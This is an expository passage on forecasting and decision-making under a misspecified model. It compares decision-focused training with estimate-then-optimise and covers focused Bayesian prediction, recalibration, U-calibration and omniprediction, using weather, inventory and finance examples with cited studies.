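Elmachtoub and colleagues checked these rankings in simulations with five products. Demand for product j had a mean of 3j and a standard deviation of 1. The model assumed a mean of jθ for product j and estimated the single number θ. With 10 to 50 observations, estimate-then-optimise had the lowest regret and sample average approximation had the highest. When the model instead assumed standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the five products, the ranking reversed at every sample size.

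Decision-focused training could not remove all the regret in this second case, because one parameter cannot correct five different errors. The best order for the first product requires θ = −0.87, while the best order for the fifth requires θ = 3. Sample average approximation sets each order separately, so it avoids this conflict.

The same reversal occurred with a limit on total stock, with demand that depended on two inputs, and in a portfolio problem. The ranking changed gradually as the researchers gradually moved the assumed standard deviations from the right values to the wrong ones.

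### What if the model is only slightly wrong?

The 2023 theorems concern very large samples, in which even a tiny fault in the model can decide the ranking. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, examined what happens before that point. They split each method's regret into terms that shrink at different rates:

estimate-then-optimise: regret ≈ κ₁ + A/√n + B₁/n

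decision-focused training: regret ≈ κ₂ + B₂/n.

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the lasting regrets, while A, B₁ and B₂ vary randomly with the sample. The researchers say that decision-focused training has a "universal double benefit", meaning that neither of its two leading terms is ever worse. First, κ₂ is never larger than κ₁. Second, decision-focused training has no 1/√n term, because it settles where the expected cost is lowest within the model family, and small parameter errors there barely change the cost. Estimate-then-optimise usually settles where the expected cost is not at its minimum, so a small error in one direction raises the cost and one in the other direction lowers it. These changes average out to zero, so the second benefit is less variable regret, not lower average regret. Both benefits disappear when the model is right.

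If the merchant assumes a standard deviation of 1.1 and has 10,000 observations, estimate-then-optimise has a lasting regret of €0.0068, and its regret typically varies by €0.0014 around that. Decision-focused training has an average regret of about €0.0002.

Neither method always has the smaller 1/n term. When the model is nearly right, estimate-then-optimise can have the smaller one because its parameter estimates vary less. Decision-focused training is then more likely to keep regret below κ₁, but estimate-then-optimise can be less likely to produce very large regret. A user with a slightly wrong model may therefore have to choose between a better typical result and a lower risk of a very bad one.

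The 2025 paper gives bounds for finite samples, but they are hard to use in practice. One error term can be as large as a constant times q^(9/4)/√n, where q is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. Even if the constant were 1, a model with ten parameters would need about 32,000 observations to bring this term down to 1, and above 1 it is too large to limit a probability. The researchers also warned in 2023 that a correct model may need so many parameters that a simpler, wrong one gives better decisions when data are limited.

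### Training on the score that matters

Econometricians have studied the same trade-off for scores instead of decision costs. In ordinary Bayesian forecasting, the modeller gives each possible parameter value a prior weight and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data. The likelihood is e raised to minus the total log score. Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2019), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, replace the log score with whichever proper score matters to the user:

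new weight ∝ prior weight × exp(−w × total score).

The constant w sets how quickly the data override the prior. The researchers proved that, for any reasonable w, the weights concentrate on the parameters with the best expected score as data accumulate.

They tested the method on simulated daily financial returns with changing volatility and a long left tail of losses. The simplest model forecast a normal distribution whose variance depended on the previous day's return. A more flexible one blended two fitted models, one of which allowed for skewness. Starting with 500 days of data, the researchers refitted each model daily and scored 2,000 one-day forecasts. For the tails, they used the censored likelihood score described earlier, applied to the lowest or highest 10% of returns. Lower scores are better:

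| Model | Trained on | Log score | Lower-tail score | Upper-tail score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Log score | 1.361 | 0.409 | 0.275 |
| Simple | Lower tail | 1.444 | 0.394 | 0.383 |
| Simple | Upper tail | 3.007 | 1.416 | 0.240 |
| Blend | Log score | 1.290 | 0.390 | 0.245 |
| Blend | Lower tail | 1.305 | 0.387 | 0.261 |
| Blend | Upper tail | 1.290 | 0.392 | 0.241 |

For the simple model, training on a tail improved the score for that tail, by 4% for losses and 13% for gains. But training on large gains made its forecasts of losses much worse, with a lower-tail score more than three times as high as when it was trained on the log score. An investor who used those forecasts to judge possible losses would have been badly misled.

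The blend gained much less from focused training, perhaps partly because it had only one free parameter, which set the weights on its components, and so had little room to adjust. But replacing the simple model with the blend, while still training on the log score, achieved most of the improvement that focused training gave the simple model in the upper tail, and did better than that training in the lower tail. When a general score gives poor results in the tail, a better model may therefore help as much as a different loss.

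Even with a badly wrong model, the advantage of focused training for the lower tail became clear only after about 600 test days, when the model had more than 1,100 days of data.

Loaiza-Maya and colleagues found similar gains in real data. Focused training improved forecasts of daily returns on the S&P 500 and a US dollar index in nearly all cases. On 23,000 annual series from the M4 forecasting competition, training a standard exponential smoothing model on a score for prediction intervals almost always did better on that score than fitting the same model by maximum likelihood. A later review, *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (2022), concludes that focused prediction will often outperform likelihood-based prediction on the chosen score when the model is misspecified.

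### Being wrong is not enough

A wrong model benefits from focused training only if it can adjust in a way that improves the chosen score. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, tested this using simulated returns with different degrees of misspecification. They fitted the same kind of simple normal model to at least 1,000 days of data and scored 5,000 one-day forecasts. In the misspecified cases, the true volatility changed more persistently than the model allowed, and the returns followed Student t distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal. These are the scores for the lowest 10% of returns:

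| True returns and model | Trained on log score | Trained on lower-tail score |
|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 0.376 | 0.377 |
| Slightly heavy tails | 0.525 | 0.524 |
| Moderately heavy tails | 0.533 | 0.530 |
| Very heavy tails | 0.568 | 0.520 |
| Very heavy tails, model's mean fixed at zero | 0.568 | 0.565 |

When the model was correct, training on the log score did very slightly better than focused training even for the lower tail, as the theory of estimate-then-optimise would predict. The gain from focused training grew as the model became more misspecified, reaching 8% for very heavy tails.

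Fixing the mean at zero almost eliminated that gain. The model could no longer move its centre to fit one tail, and any change in its width affected both tails equally. Training on the upper tail even gave a slightly better lower-tail score, 0.564, than training on the lower tail did. Martin and colleagues conclude that a seemingly harmless restriction can remove the benefit of choosing the right score. In their tests on real stock returns, focused training did help, slightly more with single models than with blends.

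### How can a modeller tell which case applies?

The most direct test is to train the model both ways on increasing amounts of data, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 cases, and compare the costs of the resulting decisions on the same later period. The difference in average cost estimates the difference in regret, even though the regrets themselves are unknown.

If the decision loss of estimate-then-optimise levels off as training data increase, while that of decision-focused training falls below it, the model is wrong in a way that matters to the user. If both approach the same level and estimate-then-optimise reaches it with less data, its model is probably good enough for this decision. The modeller can estimate how large a gap sampling error alone would produce by repeating the comparison on data simulated from the fitted model, since the model is correct for those data.

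This test can require many cases. If the merchant assumes a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, costs stay 1.8% higher, but the average difference in daily costs reaches twice its standard error only after about 900 test days.

Checking the part of the forecast that determines the decision can be quicker. Demand should exceed the merchant's order on 16.7% of days, but with the wrong standard deviation it does so on only 12.3%. About 290 test days are enough for this gap to reach twice its standard error. For other decisions, the modeller can shift every action slightly in the same direction and see whether the average loss on held-out cases falls. Either check is worth repeating for different seasons or types of weather, because orders that are too high in summer and too low in winter can look right on average.

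The modeller can also compare the fitted parameters. If the model is right, training on the log score and training on the decision loss should give the same parameters apart from sampling error, which the modeller can estimate by refitting on resampled data. A larger difference suggests that the model is misspecified, but it does not establish that decision-focused training will help, as the example with the fixed mean shows. The modeller should therefore still choose between the two fits by comparing their decision loss on held-out cases.

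If estimate-then-optimise levels off at a higher cost, the modeller should also try fitting a more flexible model by the same method. In the simulation of financial returns, this alone achieved most of the upper-tail improvement from focused training, without the harm focused training did to the rest of the forecast.

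## Can one forecast serve many users?

A modeller can train or compare models on a decision cost only if someone has written that cost down. A public weather service issues one forecast for farmers, harbour masters, hospitals and grid operators, and knows few of their costs. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in medicine. A company might sell the same model to many clinics. The model estimates the probabilities of several skin diseases from a photograph. The clinics offer different treatments, so their costs differ, and a clinic's costs change whenever a new treatment arrives.

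Training for one known user can also harm others. When the merchant described earlier assumed too large a standard deviation for demand, decision-focused training lowered the forecast mean from 3 tonnes to 2.03 so that the merchant would order the right amount. A second merchant, for whom a surplus and a shortage cost the same, should order the median. With this forecast, they would order 2.03 tonnes instead of 3 and pay 43% more than necessary. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood gives the second merchant the right order but costs the first 33% extra.

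### Correcting the probabilities after training

Some errors are easy to repair without knowing anyone's costs. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance on many days, but it happens on 20% of them. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.15 trusts the forecast and stays unprotected, at an average cost of 0.20 per unit of loss, when protection would have cost 0.15.

Recalibration means replacing the stated probability with the frequency observed after past forecasts of the same kind. Once 10% becomes 20%, the user protects and pays 0.15, without anyone training a new model. With about 250 past forecasts of 10%, an observed frequency of 20% is two standard errors above this user's ratio of 0.15. Since real forecasts take many values, *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes a method that sorts past forecasts into bins with roughly equal numbers of cases and uses the frequency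 in each bin.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, define the Calibration Decision Loss as the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain from recalibration. In the example, this loss is 1/9, or about 0.11, for a user who changes action at a probability just above 0.1. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that a forecasting method is calibrated if and only if no user with bounded payoffs could gain from recalibration.

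Recalibration cannot separate days with the same forecast. Suppose half of the days with a 10% forecast have a north-westerly wind, and the event happens on 35% of those and 5% of the others. After recalibration the forecast is 20% on all of them, so the user protects every time and pays 0.15 a day. Protecting only on the north-westerly days would cost 0.10 a day on average.

### A promise to every user

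Kleinberg and colleagues start with a modest promise, that no user should lose much by following the forecaster instead of the event's overall frequency, β. For a proper score S and T forecasts, the regret is

Reg(S) = Σₜ S(pₜ, yₜ) − Σₜ S(β, yₜ).

The U-calibration error is the largest regret, measured against β rather than the true distribution, over all proper scores with values between −1 and 1. Since a user's loss is a proper score, a low U-calibration error limits the regret of every user with bounded losses.

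Low regret on one score does not ensure that a forecast serves every user well. The overconfident forecaster described earlier, who always says 0 or 100% and is right 80% of the time, beats a constant 50% on the Brier score. But a user with a ratio r below one half loses (0.2 − r)/2 more per event than with the constant forecast. Users with ratios below 0.2 are therefore worse off following this forecaster, as are those above 0.8, while those in between are better off. The Brier score averages over all these users, and the gains outweigh the losses.

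The same thing can happen with any bounded proper score whose dome is curved. Kleinberg and colleagues choose an error rate at which the forecaster who says only 0% or 100% scores the same as the constant forecast. They then flatten the middle of the dome without changing its ends. This improves the constant forecast's score and leaves the forecaster's unchanged, so a user with the new score would do better with the constant forecast than by following the forecaster.

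Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the largest regret among cost-loss users is at least half the worst regret across all possible scores. A forecaster can therefore estimate the worst regret to within a factor of two by plotting regret against the cost-loss ratio, without searching every score.

They also give a method whose expected U-calibration error grows only in proportion to √T, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Average regret therefore shrinks as 1/√T, the same rate as for a forecaster who knows a single user's loss function in advance. Full calibration is slower to achieve in this setting. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) points out that some users could have lower regret than √T.

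Each day, the forecaster publishes a random probability near the event's past frequency. The scatter narrows as the record grows, to a standard deviation of about one percentage point after 10,000 forecasts. Without the randomness, an unlucky sequence of outcomes could go against every forecast, with the event happening whenever its stated chance was below 50% and never otherwise.

But this method ignores today's weather. U-calibration guarantees only that forecasts are no worse for users than the long-run frequency.

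### Competing with rules that use the weather

Omniprediction sets a higher standard. The forecast must serve each user about as well as the best rule in some family, such as "protect in a north-westerly wind". Gopalan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, define an omnipredictor as a forecast p(x) that satisfies, for every cost c in a chosen family,

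E c(a(p(x)), y) ≤ min E c(h(x), y) + ε.

Here x is the input, a(p) is the Bayes act when the event has probability p, and the minimum is over all rules h in the family. The best rule can differ from user to user, but the same forecast p must work for all of them. Users can decide on their costs later, without retraining.

Two conditions are enough to guarantee this. For the user with a ratio of 0.15 and the north-westerly rule, they are:

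- **Threshold calibration.** On days when the forecast is at or below 0.15, the average forecast equals the event's frequency.
- **Multiaccuracy.** On days when the rival rule would leave the user unprotected, the average forecast also equals the event's frequency.

To see why, suppose outcomes were drawn from the forecast probabilities. The forecast would then be correct, so no rule could have a lower average cost than its Bayes act. Protection costs 0.15 whatever happens, so a user's average cost depends only on how often they protect and how many events occur on unprotected days. Threshold calibration makes the Bayes act's average cost the same under real outcomes as under the simulated ones, and multiaccuracy does the same for the rival rule. The rival rule therefore can't have a lower average cost under real outcomes either. To cover all users and rules, the conditions must hold for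 every threshold and every rule.

The recalibrated forecast of 20% is not multiaccurate, because the event happens on only 5% of days without a north-westerly wind. Changing the forecast to 5% on those days and 35% on the others lowers the user's cost from 0.15 to 0.10.

Until recently, omniprediction seemed to need far more data than ordinary training. Okoroafor and colleagues report that an earlier method, which used full calibration, needed a number of cases proportional to 1/ε¹⁰. Minimising a single loss takes about 1/ε². Halving ε would have required 1,024 times as much data, rather than 4 times. They brought the requirement close to that for a single loss by using threshold calibration, but their predictor is randomised.

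*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) gives a method that achieves a similar rate without randomness. It fits a separate rule for each of many cost-loss ratios, then merges the rules into one forecast. Suppose the rule for a ratio of 0.15 puts today's probability below 0.15, while the rule for 0.4 puts it above 0.4. The method looks up past cases with the same contradiction. If the event happened in 25% of them, the published probability lies between 0.15 and 0.4. In tests on simulated data and sales forecasts, the method did about as well as a randomised one and better than older methods that enforced stronger kinds of calibration.

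Gibbs and Tibshirani also show why the promise has to be limited to a family of rules. Without that limit, the worst user's regret is small only if the forecast is close to the true probabilities. If there are eight inputs and the modeller assumes only that the true probability changes gradually with them, halving the error can take about 1,000 times as much data.

These data requirements assume that new cases resemble the old ones. In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) prove that if outcomes can follow any sequence, no forecaster can keep the promise to every user with bounded losses, even when compared with only two simple rules. However long the record, some user's average regret is at least one twelfth of the score's range. In the proof, that user's threshold is chosen after the outcomes are known. For a class of smoother proper scores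 that includes the Brier and log scores, a forecaster can still keep the promise on any sequence, with total regret growing roughly as T^(1/3).

### Recalibrating for a limited set of decisions

Calibration is much harder when there are several possible outcomes. A forecast is then a list of probabilities, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues made the task manageable by considering only users with at most K actions, since an error matters to these users only if it could change their action. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

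1. Consider every way of dividing the forecasts into K groups according to the action that some user would take.
2. Find the division with the largest total gap between average forecasts and observed frequencies.
3. In each group of that division, add the gap to every forecast.

One correction raises the event's stated chance from 10% to 20%. Each correction lowers the squared error, and the algorithm stops when no division has a gap above a chosen tolerance ε. The forecasts are then approximately decision calibrated for all these users, and no user would do noticeably better by following a rule meant for another. The number of rounds is at most proportional to K/ε², and the amount of data needed grows polynomially with the numbers of outcomes and actions.

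In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the algorithm's main benefit to users was letting them know their losses in advance. The tests used a neural network that sorts skin lesions into seven categories, with 500 random loss functions and three actions for each. Within about five rounds, predicted losses were much closer to the losses incurred, although the incurred losses fell only slightly. The network's accuracy improved by 0.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the benefits were smaller and overfitting was a bigger problem.

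### Small errors near a threshold

A forecast can be very close to calibrated and still lead a user to the wrong decision every day. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an example. On half of all days, the forecast chance of rain is 50.01% and it never rains. On the others, it is 49.99% and it always rains. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is above 50% is always wrong. Yet the smooth calibration error, which allows only corrections that change gradually with the forecast, is about 0.01%. It is this small because the forecast is almost the same as a constant 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated.

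With a record of outcomes, the user could learn to read 50.01% as no chance of rain and 49.99% as certain rain. Hartline and colleagues instead add random noise to the forecasts, which doesn't require the outcomes. If the average distance to a calibrated forecast is ε, noise of about √ε limits every user's loss to an amount proportional to √ε. In the example, normal noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point makes the umbrella decision right on 49.6% of days, nearly as often as the constant forecast would.

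They prove that no such correction can improve on the √ε rate. Training directly for low decision loss does better when forecasts arrive one at a time and outcomes can follow any sequence. Hu and Wu's method reduces the average loss from miscalibration roughly as 1/√T, while adding noise to a forecast with the lowest possible smooth calibration error cannot guarantee a rate faster than 1/T^(1/3). After 10,000 forecasts, the two rates give about 1% and 5%, ignoring constants.

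The umbrella example is artificial, but good training tends to lower the smooth calibration error, which is a poor measure of how well forecasts serve users with sharp thresholds. A forecaster who knows some common thresholds can check the observed frequencies just above and below each one. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) develops more general measures that bound the harm to any user and that forecasters can estimate from small samples.

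### How far do these promises extend beyond yes-or-no events?

The omniprediction methods above and the results on smooth calibration cover only binary events. Zhao and colleagues allow any finite number of outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues extend U-calibration to K outcomes, with regret growing as K√T. Their guarantee is slightly weaker than in the binary case, because it limits the expected regret of each user chosen in advance, but not the expected regret of whichever user turns out worst. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends the combination of calibration and multiaccuracy to several outcomes.

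A forecast can be calibrated for each outcome separately and still mislead some users. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, adapted here to weather, dry days, rain and snow are equally common. Of the days given a two-thirds chance of dry weather, two-thirds are dry, and every other stated probability is also right on average. But when the forecast is two-thirds dry and one-third rain, it always rains. A user who prepares for dry weather only when they see that forecast is wrong every time they prepare, and would do better using the long-run frequencies.

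A map of wind speeds has far more than three outcomes. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) extends omniprediction to numerical outcomes when users' losses change gradually with the outcome. The harbour master's loss jumps at 20 m/s, so it qualifies only if the forecaster turns wind speed into a yes-or-no event at that threshold. For one quantity, the amount of data needed grows polynomially as the tolerance shrinks. For several quantities together, it generally grows exponentially with their number. With ten wind levels per site, two sites have 100 possible combinations and ten sites have ten billion. Some families of losses from economics need much less data.

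None of these methods gives a practical guarantee for every user of a whole weather map. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) argues that decision calibration remains feasible with many quantities and still gives users good reason to act on the forecast. A weather service can therefore recalibrate for decisions it knows about, such as whether to close each port in a gale. If it corrects each event separately, it also has to check that the corrected probabilities are consistent, since the chance of wind above 22 m/s cannot exceed the chance of wind above 20 m/s. Users who depend on several ports at once still need a good joint forecast.

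### One model, tuned versions or separate models?

A forecasting service with many users could organise its work in three ways:

| Arrangement | Cost | Data needed | Honesty of the published probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general model, with corrections by users | One model to train and maintain, plus a small correction for each user | Everyone's data train the model; a correction near one threshold may need a few hundred cases | Everyone sees the same probabilities, and the service can check their calibration |
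| A general model fine-tuned for each task | One large training run, then a shorter run and a test for each task | Shared data for the main model, plus enough cases per task to show a gain | Each version may suit its own task and distort others; keeping a general score in the loss limits this |
| A separate model for each user | Full training and maintenance every time | Usually the most, because each model needs enough data of its own | Training on decision loss alone can give good actions from wrong probabilities |

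The general model is the best starting point when there are many users or their costs often change, but corrections to its forecasts go out of date. Suppose an upgrade fixes the earlier fault, so that events forecast at 10% now happen 10% of the time. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.15 who still reads 10% as 20% will protect unnecessarily, at an expected cost of 0.15 instead of 0.10. The service should therefore recalibrate forecasts of common events after each upgrade and leave users to choose their actions.

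Fine-tuning is worth testing when a user's costs remain too high after recalibration. In the north-westerly example, a model that distinguished the two kinds of day would save a further 0.05 per unit of loss. But adding wind direction to the general model might save as much and also help other users, so the service should try that first.

A separate model makes most sense for a user with high stakes, stable costs, a long record and private information, such as a wind farm that knows which turbines are under repair. That user should not share the model's probabilities unless they pass the same calibration checks as the public forecast. If a model trained only on the harbour master's costs gives a 30% chance of a gale, the port should close, but a crane operator with a cost-loss ratio of 0.25 cannot assume that the true chance is above 25%.
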